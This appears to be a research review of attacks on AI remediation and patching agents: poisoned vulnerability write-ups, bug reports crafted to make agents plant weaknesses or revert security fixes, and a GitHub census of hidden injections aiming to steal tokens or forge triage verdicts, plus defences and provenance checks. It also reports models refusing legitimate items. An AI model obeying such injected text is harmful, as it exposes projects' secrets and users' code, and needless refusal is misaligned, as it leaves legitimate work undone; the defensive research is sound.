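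The agent had to solve 11 capture-the-flag challenges, practice puzzles in which the solver exploits a deliberately vulnerable program. Park and colleagues measured the poison adoption rate, the share of cases in which the agent's strategy depended on a claim found only in the false write-up, not counting cases in which the agent only repeated the claim.

In some tests the researchers gave the agent the false write-up along with the challenge's files, and in others the agent had to find it by searching. The search usually ranked a successful false write-up at or near the top. When an attack failed, the agent had often read the claim and rejected it, so getting the agent to read the write-up was easier than getting it to accept the claim.

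Most of the challenges came from a Korean site, and little had been written about them in English. The researchers withheld correct write-ups where necessary, so that only the false one was available. Under these conditions, every model adopted the false claim in every challenge used to compare models (five out of five for Claude, and nine out of nine each for GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro).

In four of those nine challenges, the agent dismissed a real flaw. In three it pursued an attack that couldn't work, and in two it identified the right type of flaw but got the exploit wrong. Dismissing a real flaw matters most for remediation, because a triage agent that made this mistake would close a genuine report.

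### The Verification Boundary

Agents rejected some false claims even when the researchers gave them the write-up directly. Park and colleagues explain the difference by what the agent could check a claim against, and call their classification the Verification Boundary. It depends on the claim *c*, the artifacts *S* that the agent can inspect (such as source code and configuration files), and the knowledge *K* that the model has from training:

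L(*c*; *S*, *K*) = 1 if *S* can confirm or refute *c*

L(*c*; *S*, *K*) = 2 if *S* cannot, but *K* is enough for a reliable judgement of whether *c* is plausible

L(*c*; *S*, *K*) = 3 otherwise

| Level | Example from the web shop | Adoption in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1, code-verifiable | The shop's upload function already rejects this type of file | Close to zero |
| 2, knowledge-verifiable | A popular, long-established database ignores this kind of input | Depends on the model |
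| 3, runtime-dependent | The newest release of the web server blocks this kind of request | Nearly always |

The level describes the agent's position, not whether the claim is true, so the same claim can change level. A newer model may have enough information to judge a claim that an older one could not, and an agent that obtains the web server's source code may be able to settle a claim that it could not settle before.

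The researchers assigned levels to real vulnerabilities partly by looking at which claims the agent adopted, so the finding that agents adopt level 3 claims is partly circular. The classification also fits one of the challenges poorly. The researchers list its false claim about SQLite as runtime-dependent, but when the agent worked through the full challenge, it found code that contradicted the claim and rejected it. The basic idea is still sensible, since an agent can't refute a claim with evidence it doesn't have.

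### Eleven real vulnerabilities

Park and colleagues repeated the test with 11 real CVEs and Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the false write-ups described the affected software as having a protection that would stop the attack.

Three of the vulnerabilities were well documented: one in the build server Jenkins, one in the Spring framework, and Log4Shell, the 2021 flaw in the logging library Log4j. Opus 4.6 rejected the false claim in all three cases.

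The other eight became public after the model's training data ended. Opus 4.6 adopted the false claim in seven of them: React Server Components, SharePoint, n8n, Oracle E-Business Suite, Windows Server Update Services, OpenSSL and Apache Tika. It rejected the false claim about the eighth, a flaw in how the Redis database runs scripts, citing specific knowledge of how Redis confines scripts. An earlier Claude model had adopted that claim.

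Severity made no visible difference. The well-documented flaws scored from 9.8 to 10.0, and the seven for which the agent was misled scored from 8.8 to 10.0.

The gap between seven out of eight and none out of three is striking, but the researchers chose claims that the CVE description alone couldn't settle. React, OpenSSL and Tika are open source, so a remediation agent could have checked at least some of the claims by reading their code. None of the tested agents tried to look up the exact version or probe the running software, so the results show their default behavior, which may fall well short of what they could have done.

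### Why new vulnerabilities are the worst case

When a vulnerability is new, the model's training data doesn't cover it, few people have written about it, and the vendor may not have published guidance, so a single false write-up can be most of the evidence an agent has. Park and colleagues call this an information monopoly. Agents consistently adopted runtime-dependent claims under a full monopoly, adopted fewer when there was some competing evidence, and adopted none when the contrary evidence was strong.

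This is also when a company most needs outside information. An agent restricted to well-established sources would lose little useful information about Log4Shell, but a flaw that became public this morning has no such sources yet. NIST's decision to leave many CVE records without analysis probably lengthens this early period.

The Redis case shows that a newer model can judge more claims from memory, but new vulnerabilities keep appearing after any model's training ends. An agent that can install the affected version and try the exploit depends much less on that memory.

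### Telling the agent to verify

Park and colleagues tried two defences, one of which was verification prompting. This tells the agent to separate claims it can confirm using the available material from those it can't. They tested it on five challenges with runtime-dependent claims, where the agent had adopted the false claim 100% of the time. Adoption fell to 0% in four challenges and to about 0% in the fifth.

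This is more encouraging than the Verification Boundary would suggest, because an agent can evidently avoid relying on a claim it can't refute. The agent still couldn't disprove the claims, but it marked them as unverified and went back to a strategy based on the source code.

The result is surprising, given that a warning about tool output failed in Tenet's tests and markers around outside text failed in IssueTrojanBench. Perhaps a concrete task, sorting claims, helps the model more than a general reason for suspicion. But five challenges are very few, and the researchers didn't write any false claims with this prompt in mind. They acknowledge that an attacker could make an unverifiable claim look as if the code supported it.

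Similar prompts had little effect in a study of ordinary bug fixing. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) had agents state their understanding of a bug before editing any code. The share of runs that fixed the bug went from 65.2% to 64.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 44.4% to 46.0% with GPT-5. GPT-5 also did no better when it had to write a failing test first, fixing the bug in 44.0% of runs.

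Marking a claim as unverified also doesn't establish whether it is true. If the shop's agent can't confirm that a server setting blocks the attack, it still has to decide how urgent the flaw is. The cautious rule is to ignore reassuring claims until someone confirms them. Under this rule, the agent will treat some harmless flaws as urgent, and it will have no protection against reports that exaggerate the danger.

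The other defence was to retrieve several sources and compare them. The researchers report that this substantially reduced adoption when a correct document was available, but they give no figure. Comparison fails when no correct source exists, because the agent finds only more weak evidence. An attacker could also publish the same false claim in several places. Databases also copy each other, so an agent comparing sources on the false SQLite flaws could have mistaken the copies for independent confirmation.

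If a plan rests mainly on one claim that the agent can't verify, Park and colleagues recommend finding more evidence or asking a person.

### Would the same claims mislead a patching agent?

*Poisoned Playbooks* tested agents that were trying to exploit flaws, so it is an inference that false claims would work as well on an agent that writes patches. The paper also covers only one agent design and doesn't state how many runs each percentage is based on.

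A patching agent usually has the project's source code and can run it, so it should be able to check more claims, but it may not do so. In another of Mehta's experiments, four models received reports of bugs that someone had already fixed. The right response was to submit nothing, but the models edited the code in 60% to 90% of runs, with 50 runs per model. GPT-5 had the lowest rate, at 60%.

Some of those edits may have been harmless, but an agent can check a claim that a program misbehaves simply by running the program. Park and colleagues found that agents almost always rejected false claims that they could check against the code. Mehta's result suggests that this may not hold when the agent's task assumes the claim is true.

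False statements that a model writes while reasoning can also lead to incorrect patches. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) traced 127 of 188 incorrect patches by four open-weight models to such statements about the existing code, the task or the proposed fix. When the researchers corrected a false statement just before the agent submitted its patch, the agent repaired the related defect in 89.0% of cases.

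These were the models' own mistakes, and a false claim from outside could work differently. The problem would also be hard to catch by monitoring a model's reasoning. In the study, false statements appeared in 96.7% of successful runs too, so an alarm that went off at each one would be useless.

### Three studies of misleading bug reports

Three studies tested misleading reports on program-repair agents, which write patches for reported bugs. *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (Przymus, Happe and Cito, 2026) used copies of Django, Flask, pip, Requests and scikit-learn, five well-known Python projects. *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) and *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) started from SWE-bench, a collection of real issues with tests that check whether a patch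 works. The reports in these two studies described a genuine bug and added misleading material.

| Study | Agents and models | Sample | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Przymus and colleagues | SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 51 reports | The patch does what the attacker wanted, whether or not it passes the tests | 90% of reports |
| Chen and colleagues | Three agents and five Claude and Gemini models, in 12 combinations | 300 tasks | The patch contains insecure code that the rest of the program calls | 71% to 91% of patches that fixed the bug and passed the tests |
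| Trad and colleagues | mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5-Mini, MiniMax-M2.5 or DeepSeek-R | 750 reports from 150 tasks | The patch passes the tests and contains the intended weakness | 48.5% to 54.0% of all runs |

The success rates aren't directly comparable because Chen and colleagues counted only patches that worked, and the agents often failed to fix the bug. For example, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 45% of the bugs, and 87% of its working patches were insecure, so about 39% of the reports led to an insecure patch that passed the tests. As a share of working patches, Trad and colleagues' results would be 74% to 83%, close to Chen's.

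Przymus and colleagues tested bug reports designed to cause four kinds of harm. Thirteen of the 14 reports meant to undo the fix for an earlier CVE succeeded. Ten of another 14 got the agent to add insecure code. A separate ten targeted the CI workflow, and all of them produced code that could leak secrets or let an outsider run commands there. The remaining 13 were meant only to waste the project's time and computing budget, and all of them worked. Excluding those 13, 33 of 38 reports succeeded (87%). A security researcher and a penetration tester judged the results together.

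Insecure code isn't always exploitable. Chen and colleagues wrote inputs to trigger the planted weakness and succeeded with 10% to 73% of the working patches, depending on the agent and model. They call this a lower bound because they tried only a limited set of inputs. Trad and colleagues used a test program to confirm that the weaknesses in their study could be triggered, but the planted code took its input from settings on the machine that runs the program. An outsider usually can't change those settings, so many of the patches would be hard to exploit without some other means of access.

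The attacks also depend on how well the attacker prepares. Trad and colleagues reran Chen and colleagues' attack on 100 tasks with three models, and it succeeded in only 18.8% to 26.4% of runs. Chen's team had used different models and had refined each report using the patches that an agent produced. Trad's team also had to reconstruct the reports for four of the five types of weakness, because Chen's team hadn't released them. It isn't clear how much each difference mattered. Simin Chen and Baishakhi Ray worked on both studies, so the rerun isn't an independent replication.

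Trad's team also tested its own reports beforehand, trying each one on an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro and revising it until the agent added the weakness. A real attacker could do the same, so the test is realistic, but it measures the success of reports that had already worked on one agent.

Trad and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.5 the 206 reports that had fooled all three of their models. It produced insecure patches that passed the tests for 85.4% of them, which shows that attacks that work on several models tend to work on another one. The researchers suggest that better coding models may be easier to fool because they follow instructions more closely. This experiment can't show that, because it left out every report that had failed against at least one of the three models.

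Agents also write insecure patches when no attacker is involved. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, and confirmed 170 cases in 1,030 runs where code passed the functional checks but was insecure. In 30.6% of those cases, the agent had introduced a new weakness. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025) found weaknesses such as command injection, where a program runs an attacker's input as a command, in patches from all four agent systems it examined. Trad and colleagues counted only the specific weakness that each report was meant to cause, so these ordinary mistakes can't explain the rates they found.

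### Why a harmful patch can pass every test

A functional test runs the program with a chosen input and checks the result. A patch can fix the reported bug and also add code that runs only under some unusual condition. If no test meets that condition, the added code never runs and the patch passes every test. Both Chen and colleagues and Trad and colleagues relied on this gap in testing.

Security fixes often make a program refuse something it used to accept. If no test checks that the program refuses it, an agent can undo the fix without failing a test.

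Przymus and colleagues ran the full test suites on their patches. Of the 14 patches meant to undo CVE fixes, seven failed, three caused extra failures but no more than the project normally tolerates, and four caused no extra failures. So half could have passed an automatic check, even though these projects are unusually well maintained. Smaller projects with fewer tests would probably catch fewer bad patches. Across all 51 reports, 12 patches failed and 35 caused no new failures.

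All ten patches aimed at the CI workflow passed. Their harmful code was in the tests, so in a poorly isolated workflow it would do its damage before the results came back.

Projects could catch more reversals by turning the exploit for each fixed vulnerability into a permanent test. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair system built on this idea. One agent writes a working exploit, and another patches the program until the exploit fails. The first agent then looks for a different way to exploit the same flaw. The final patch must block every exploit that worked.

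The researchers ran the system on 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects. In 41% of runs, the attacking agent found another working exploit after the patch had blocked the original one, so even a test built from a real attack can make a patch look more complete than it is. The extra rounds helped only moderately. The final patches blocked 84.7% of a separate set of exploits that neither agent had seen, compared with 78.1% for patches Claude Code wrote in a single attempt.

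People make the same mistake. Iranmanesh and colleagues describe a flaw in the Java library plexus-utils that let attackers unpack files outside the intended folder. In 2016, its developers added a check that stopped the reported attack. But the check compared folder names as plain text, so it also accepted a neighbouring folder whose name began the same way. The developers corrected this more than nine years later.

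*PatchBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents' patches. The best of 11 agents solved only 59% of 213 patching tasks, and many of the failed patches blocked one symptom but left other routes to the same flaw open. A reviewer who sees an incomplete patch therefore can't easily tell whether someone misled the agent or the agent did a mediocre job.

### What reproducing the bug can catch

If the attacking agent in *P2Patch* can't produce a working exploit at the start, the system reports a failure and writes no patch. This rule would probably have stopped the false SQLite reports that Berger couldn't reproduce.

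It would help much less against the reports of Chen and colleagues and of Trad and colleagues, which described real bugs that an agent could reproduce. The harmful code was added to a genuine repair.

Reports that ask an agent to undo a security fix can pass the same check. If a fix makes a program reject certain input, and someone reports the rejection as a bug, the agent will reproduce it. The report describes the behaviour accurately, but the behaviour is not a mistake. To find that out, the agent would have to look up why the developers made the change. The project's history often contains the reason, so an agent could check the claim if told to.

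### Defences the three studies tested

Ready-made filters for injected instructions and harmful content were nearly useless for screening reports before the repair started. In tests by Przymus and colleagues, Meta's two PromptGuard filters together flagged three of the 51 reports, IBM's Granite Guardian flagged five, and Meta's LlamaGuard flagged none. Chen and colleagues found that a harmful-content detector did no better than chance and a filter for unnatural wording did worse. A politely written complaint about a bug contains nothing these filters are designed to detect. Rewording the reports before the agent read them barely helped either. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share of working patches that were insecure fell from 80% to 76%.

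General-purpose models did better when researchers asked them to look for anything suspicious. OpenAI's o4-mini caught 24 of the 51 reports (47%) and raised three false alarms on 100 genuine issues from the Requests project. GPT-4.1-mini caught 12 and raised 34 false alarms, which would make it unusable in practice.

Przymus and colleagues emphasise that attackers have a cost advantage. Writing a misleading report cost about $0.0003, while checking one with the o4-mini filter cost about $0.003 and running the repair agent cost $0.87 on average. But almost any project can afford $0.003 per report. The bigger problem is that the filter missed more than half of the attacks.

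GitHub's code scanner CodeQL flagged none of the 51 finished patches. Copilot's automatic review made security-related remarks about 30 of them, but only one of these remarks was among its prominent comments. Many of the others were in low-confidence comments that a reviewer has to open. Together, o4-mini's filter and Copilot's review would catch 35 of the 51 attacks (69%) if a person read every remark and acted on it.

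In the study by Trad and colleagues, the scanners Semgrep and Bandit flagged 31.6% to 39.6% and 10.4% to 13.2% of the successful malicious patches, respectively. Semgrep did best on weaknesses that involve an obviously dangerous function and worse on those that depend on context.

Their strongest defence gave a model the report, the patch and the scanners' findings. It classified 65.9% of cases correctly on average, and 75.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the four models they tried. These figures combine missed attacks with false alarms, so they don't show how many genuine repairs the defence would block. With the same set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 98.1% of cases correctly on the older attack by Chen and colleagues, so high accuracy against one attack doesn't guarantee high accuracy against another.

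Trad and colleagues also examined the reasons the models gave in 600 cases where this combined defence missed an attack. In 359, the model accepted the harmful code as part of an ordinary fix or feature. In another 161, it looked for an explicit statement of malicious intent, which a competent attacker would never include. The researchers had asked the models whether a repair request was adversarial. It might work better to ask the narrower question of whether fixing this bug requires this code, because the model wouldn't have to guess the reporter's intent.

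## How often such attacks occur and how well they work

The success rates reported so far don't measure how often anyone attempts these attacks. The best evidence of attempts against remediation agents is Nakibly and Babo's census of hidden text on GitHub, published in November 2026.

### Searching 142.7 million items

The census covers text that an agent receives but GitHub doesn't display to people. This text is nearly always an HTML comment, a note in the markup of an issue.

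Nakibly and Babo collected every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026, about 95 million. They added about 47.6 million issues, pull requests, comments and reviews dating back to August 2025 from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity. The archive is far from complete; for August 2026, it held about 2% as many issues as their own collection. They also downloaded the READMEs of the two million repositories with the most stars, GitHub's measure of popularity.

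Nakibly and Babo searched a month of data for typical attack phrases, but 116 of the 123 candidates were false alarms, such as ordinary English or security researchers quoting an attack. They therefore looked for signs of concealment instead, regardless of wording.

After Nakibly and Babo removed routine markers left by software tools, 4.9 million items (3.4%) contained hidden text. A fast language model flagged 34,448 of these, and a stronger one kept 13,141. Of those, 7,890 contained only hidden text from the project's own templates. GitHub copies a project's template, including any hidden notes, into each new issue or pull request, so the text appears to come from whoever filed it. Nakibly and Babo removed these cases by comparing each item with past versions of the project's templates, then reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand. They confirmed that 2,281 contained text meant for AI agents.

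| Use of the hidden text | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 (67%) | An agent claims an issue so that others leave it alone |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 (16%) | A request for code reviews in Japanese |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 (15%) | A note telling agents not to fill in a section meant for a person |
| Attacks | 43 (2%) | An attempt to make a triage agent reveal its token |

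Most of the hidden text was therefore harmless. The rate of findings more than doubled between June and September, from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new issues and pull requests, mainly because more projects used hidden text to coordinate their agents. Attacks showed no clear trend. Wider use of hidden text for coordination also creates a risk, because outsiders could type the same markers, including ones that record an approval.

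### The 43 attacks

Forty-three attacks in 142.7 million items is about one in 3.3 million. Eleven of them were near-identical issues that one account filed on a single day in its own repositories. In them, the account asked any agent fixing the bug to first follow it and star its other projects. Without those eleven, the rate is one in 4.5 million.

Nakibly and Babo counted text as an attack if it was written to make someone else's agent act against its owner's interests. They excluded clearly labelled, harmless tests but kept probes that could have collected real secrets. Six of the 43 attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use to confirm that a test worked, so the total probably includes some attempts by bug hunters.

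Nineteen attacks tried to steal secrets. Sixteen, including the eleven bait issues, tried to get the agent to do some extra task. In one of these, a user of a small game bot requested a new command and hid a million-point bonus for themselves in the request. The other eight attempted verdict forging, for example by telling a triage agent that someone had already reviewed the issue.

More than half of the attacks (24) addressed a particular agent that the project ran: a triage agent in 17 cases, a CI workflow agent in five and a code reviewer in two. Nine named the agent's actual tools or output fields, which the attackers must have looked up in the project's workflow files. Nineteen were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the search company Elastic.

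Four of the two million READMEs contained attacks, but two of the four were duplicates in renamed copies of the other two repositories. One of the two distinct texts was an instruction for visiting agents to buy a digital currency. The other was an instruction for coding agents to carry out a long installation without asking the user to confirm anything, and may have been a careless attempt at convenience. Nakibly and Babo also checked 250,000 READMEs from newly created repositories and found no attacks.

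On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks found in issues and pull requests were still online and unchanged. One had been edited and eight deleted. Seven of the deleted attacks were bait issues that their own author had removed, and only one had been removed by a targeted project. Maintainers had closed some of the other issues, but the text of a closed issue stays online, and an agent that searches old reports for duplicates may still read it.

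### Why 97% of the alarms were wrong

Before the manual review, the classifier labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks. Only 32 were real, so about 97% of those labels were wrong. It put the other 11 real attacks in a separate category, for steering what an agent writes.

This sounds like a terrible classifier, but the main problem is that attacks are so rare. The 987 false alarms came from 142.7 million items, or about 6.9 per million. Real attacks occurred at 0.30 per million, and the classifier labelled 74% of the known ones correctly, giving 0.22 correct alarms per million:

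share of alarms that are correct = 0.22 ÷ (0.22 + 6.9) ≈ 3%

For half the alarms to be correct, the classifier could raise at most one false alarm per 4.5 million items. These figures overstate its accuracy, because Nakibly and Babo had already removed the template text. However, 157 of the false alarms were hidden text that did address an agent but was not an attack.

The average rate is also a poor guide for any particular project. At one attack in 3.3 million items, a project that receives 1,000 items a year would expect one attack every 3,300 years. But Google's Gemini CLI repository received four of the 43 attacks between March and August 2026. GitHub numbers a repository's issues and pull requests in a single sequence, and the last of the four was number 28,901. That is one attack in about 7,200 items, some 460 times the average, even counting everything filed since the project began.

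The comparison is rough, because it leaves out comments and picks the most-attacked project after the fact. But anyone who runs a public triage agent on a famous repository should plan for a rate closer to the higher one. At the higher rate, the same classifier would produce about 103 correct alarms and seven false ones per million items, so 94% of its alarms would be correct. This assumes that false alarms stay equally rare, which is optimistic for a project whose users often discuss AI agents.

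### Replaying the attacks against five models

Nakibly and Babo tested whether the 43 attacks could work by giving each one to five models. They told each model to act as the kind of agent the attack targeted, such as a triage agent, and offered it four simulated tools for running commands, reading files, adding labels and posting comments. They recorded which tools the model tried to use in its first response but ran none of them.

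OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, complied with eight attacks (19%), one of them only partly. GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 complied with none.

The 19% understates the danger to triage agents, because seven of Luna's eight failures were among the 17 attacks aimed at them, a rate of 41%. Four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict succeeded against Luna, as did four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. A project that runs an agent on every new issue has a financial reason to choose a small, fast model like this one.

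No attack succeeded against the other models, which is encouraging, but each model responded only once to each attack. Even with 43 independent attacks, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%, and the eleven bait issues were hardly independent.

Opus returned no answer for 22 of the 43 items and Sonnet for 16, which blocked the attack but left the legitimate task undone. When the researchers removed the HTML comments, Opus still refused six items and Sonnet four, apparently because of the visible text. Such refusals could hinder remediation, because genuine reports routinely discuss exploits and stolen credentials. In 24 runs, Sonnet responded safely without refusing by pointing out the injection, and it often finished the task as well.

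No model complied with an attack once the HTML comments were removed. This was almost guaranteed, because the census contains only attacks in hidden text, and the researchers counted an action as compliance only if the model didn't also take it without that text. The result confirms that removing HTML comments stops attacks that depend on them, but it doesn't cover attacks in visible text.

### What other measurements count

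Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, looked for injections on the open web, which a remediation agent reaches when it follows a link in an advisory or reads documentation. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, manually reviewed the matches, and found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. Searches of two services that scan internet servers added about 3,300, for a total of 15,387.

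Nakibly and Babo compare their 16 findings per million items on GitHub with roughly 13 per million pages on the web. However, the web figure is all 15,387 injections divided by the number of addresses from Common Crawl alone. Using only Common Crawl's results, the rate is about ten injections, on eight pages, per million addresses. The web census also counts known phrases, whether visible or hidden, while the GitHub census counts hidden text in any wording.

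The motives differed even more. Over half of the web injections were meant to make an AI system produce rubbish, and many others were meant to stop it from copying the site's content or make it reveal that it was a bot. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or the system's own instructions. As a share of all findings, attempts to steal secrets were about ten times as common on GitHub as on the web.

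Site operators wrote 81% of the injections in Common Crawl's pages. Only 220 (2%) were in material such as forum posts and blog comments, the nearest equivalent of a stranger's GitHub issue. The low number of thefts on the web is therefore weak evidence that a project is safe if it lets strangers write to its agent.

Google also scanned Common Crawl and published its results in April 2026. Its researchers searched for typical injection phrases, had Gemini judge the intent of each match and then checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and a few crude attempts at theft or destruction, mostly by people who seemed to be experimenting. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no counts, so it is unclear how many cases this represents.

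Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) reports that detections of longer malicious inputs rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of observed prompts. That is more than 30,000 times the rate of attacks in the GitHub census, but the two rates can't be compared because Check Point, a security company, counted inputs that its own product flagged as they reached AI systems. One planted page could produce many detections, and users might have typed some of the inputs directly. Check Point infers that indirect injection is growing, since long inputs are more typical of it. The inference is reasonable, but the report doesn't describe a manual review like the one that ruled out most of the alarms in the GitHub census.

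### Why demonstrations succeed more often

Attacks found in the wild usually fail in tests, while those researchers write for the purpose often work. Two further studies help explain the gap. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people attacked agents that wrote code, called tools or operated a computer. In *LivePI* (2026), Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban attacked OpenClaw on a real machine with working email, chat and web access.

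| Study | Attacks | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakibly and Babo | 43 found on GitHub | Five models with simulated tools | 19% for one model, 0% for four |
| Khodayari and colleagues | 100 found on the web | 13 models summarising a page | 1.6% overall |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 272,000 attempts by competitors | 13 models in 41 scenarios | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model |
| Zhao and colleagues | 169 written by researchers | One live agent with five models | 10.7% to 29.6%, depending on the model |
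| IssueTrojanBench | 696 written by researchers | Six combinations of agent and model | 66.5% overall |

Part of the explanation is that researchers can keep revising an attack until it works, as Trad's team did with its bug reports. Someone who hides text on a web page may never learn whether any agent read it, and many of the web injections were jokes or protests that nobody had tuned against a particular model.

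Attack success also depends on the strength of the model. In the competition, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the weakest model as against the strongest, Claude Opus 4.5. The models in IssueTrojanBench were older than those in the GitHub replay, which may account for much of the difference between 66.5% and zero. For the web injections, the success rate against small models reached 8% when they received a page as plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the signs that an instruction was hidden, so the instruction looks like part of the article. The rate was lower when the models received the full markup, but partly because long pages exceeded some models' input limits and those runs failed altogether.

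The route by which the text arrives can matter more than both. Zhao and colleagues report that every attack through a group chat succeeded against every model. These attacks were 15 of the 169 cases, and they made up 15 of the about 18 successes against the most resistant model. Attacks through all other routes succeeded about 2% of the time against that model and about 23% of the time against the least resistant one.

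What an attack asks for probably also affects whether it works. The attacks found on GitHub often asked for something obviously malicious, such as sending secrets to a stranger's server. The most successful request in IssueTrojanBench was to install a package, which looks far more ordinary.

Simulated tests can be misleading. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested 69 attacks on agents in real GitHub workflows, and 14 succeeded. It then ran the same attacks through three well-known benchmarks with simulated tools. One benchmark missed ten of the 14 and the other two missed all of them, because the simulated machines lacked things that real ones have, such as stored credentials. One of the benchmarks also predicted success for eight attacks that the real workflows blocked.

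The GitHub replay partly avoids this problem because it counted the actions a model attempted, whether or not they would have worked. But it stopped after a single response, so an agent that began by reading a file, as many do, never reached the point where it might have followed the injected instruction. The replay also used short, generic instructions in place of each project's own, which could have made the models safer or more vulnerable than the real agents.

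Nobody has tested the found and crafted attacks on the same models with the same tools, so it's impossible to say how much each of these differences contributes. Even at a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, an attacker would need only about 140 independent attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success. The competitors made attempts on that scale, but no one in the GitHub census did.

### What nobody has counted

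The GitHub census's figure of one in 3.3 million is a minimum. The census counted only attacks hidden from people, so it would have missed the best-documented case of real harm, in which the intruder at Cline put the instruction in an issue's title. It also excluded source code, commit messages and the instruction files that agents load. Isbarov and colleagues found some of the most serious weaknesses in those instruction files, because agents reviewing an outsider's proposed change treated an instruction file inside it as guidance from the project. The census included comments only through the archive's small sample. The models that screened the text may also have missed some hidden attacks, since people reviewed only what the models had flagged.

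None of these studies measured advisories, CVE records or package registries. These sources are largely public, so a similar census would be feasible, but error reports are mostly private and would be harder to count. Websites can also show an injection only to AI agents and a clean page to everyone else, so a general crawl would miss the injection.

It is also unknown how many of the 43 attacks worked on the agents they targeted. Nakibly and Babo deliberately did not interact with any live system, so the projects would have to check their own logs to find out.

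All of these counts relied on finding hidden text or suspicious phrases, so they miss false claims. To count deliberately misleading bug reports, researchers would have to check whether each report was true and, if not, whether its author had lied or made a mistake.

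## Provenance checks: what a verified origin proves

A provenance check verifies who produced a piece of data or software, by what process, and whether anyone has altered it since. It can catch a tampered file without interpreting the text to look for signs of an attack. But several malicious packages passed such checks in 2026, and the checks offer little protection when a trusted publisher passes on text that someone else wrote.

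### Signed files and signed advisories

Suppose the maintainer of the web shop's file-upload package signs an advisory. The maintainer's software computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits even one character. It then uses a private key, which only the maintainer should have, to produce a signature from the hash. The shop's software computes the hash of its own copy and checks the signature with the matching public key:

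signature = sign(private key, hash(original file))

valid = verify(public key, hash(received file), signature)

If a file's signature check succeeds, someone with the private key signed exactly that file. Whoever runs the check still needs a reliable way to learn whose key it is, and the check can't detect whether the key was stolen.

A hash can help even without a signature. The attackers who compromised the Trivy scanner redirected its version tags to their own code. A workflow that identified the scanner's GitHub action by commit hash instead of by tag would have kept running the old version.

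The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) is a standard format for machine-readable security advisories. A publisher must supply a hash and a signature for every advisory to reach the standard's highest status, "trusted provider". Red Hat and SUSE both publish in this format, and both still listed a false SQLite flaw after MITRE had rejected the record. A valid signature on those files would have confirmed only that Red Hat or SUSE issued them.

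### Attestations, Sigstore and trusted publishing

A build attestation is a signed statement about how a build system produced a file. It shows which source code a package came from, which a maintainer's signature on the package doesn't. The example in GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) records the package's name and version, the file's hash, the source repository and the build instructions.

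Most projects would struggle to protect a signing key for years, so npm relies on Sigstore, a free public signing service. According to GitHub (2023), the build system sends Sigstore a signed identity token and gets back a signing certificate, which goes to the registry with the package. The certificate expires within minutes. Sigstore also records each signature in a public log, where maintainers can look for releases they didn't make.

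Trusted publishing uses the same kind of identity token to decide who may release a package. The maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow file to accept. When that workflow runs, npm checks its token against these settings and issues a credential that expires within minutes, so there is no long-lived token to steal. npm then creates the attestation automatically. GitHub (2025) notes that this doesn't work for packages built from private repositories, so a company's internal packages will often lack attestations.

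Adopting trusted publishing doesn't disable publishing with ordinary tokens. According to npm's documentation, its command-line tool tries trusted publishing first and then falls back to them.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard that grades how hard an attestation is to forge. At build level 1 an attestation exists but may be unsigned. At level 2 a hosted build service signs it. At level 3 the service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the project's own build steps. The levels don't rate the code itself, so a program that steals passwords could qualify for level 3.

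Figures on adoption are scarce. Commit's *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing*, from around May 2026, covers only the 27 most-downloaded npm packages. Smaller projects probably use trusted publishing less. There seem to be no comparable counts for signed CSAF advisories, SLSA levels or Sigstore as a whole. For now, an agent that rejected every package without an attestation would reject a lot of legitimate software.

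### Four questions about one advisory

Suppose the maintainer's signed advisory quotes the person who found the flaw, including a false statement that servers with a certain setting are safe. The maintainer copied the statement without testing it.

| Question | What can answer it | Answer for this advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone altered the file? | Hash and signature | No |
| Who published it? | Signature and a public key the shop trusts | The maintainer |
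| Who wrote the words in it? | Author labels on each passage, if the publisher adds them | The maintainer wrote most of it; an outsider wrote the quotation |
| Are the words true and harmless? | Source code, tests and independent evidence | No, the setting gives no protection |

The signature on a security advisory covers text from an outsider as well as the maintainer's own. A CSAF advisory can credit the person who found the vulnerability, but it doesn't mark which sentences that person wrote. Attestations have the same limit. An npm package's README is part of the package file, so a valid attestation confirms that the README is unaltered, even if it contains an injected instruction.

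If the harness labels an advisory only as "verified", the model may give more weight to text quoted in it than to the same words in a forum post. It would be safer for the harness to state what it checked and what it did not, for example that the maintainer published this file but nobody has confirmed its claims. There seems to be no published test of whether such wording changes what an agent does.

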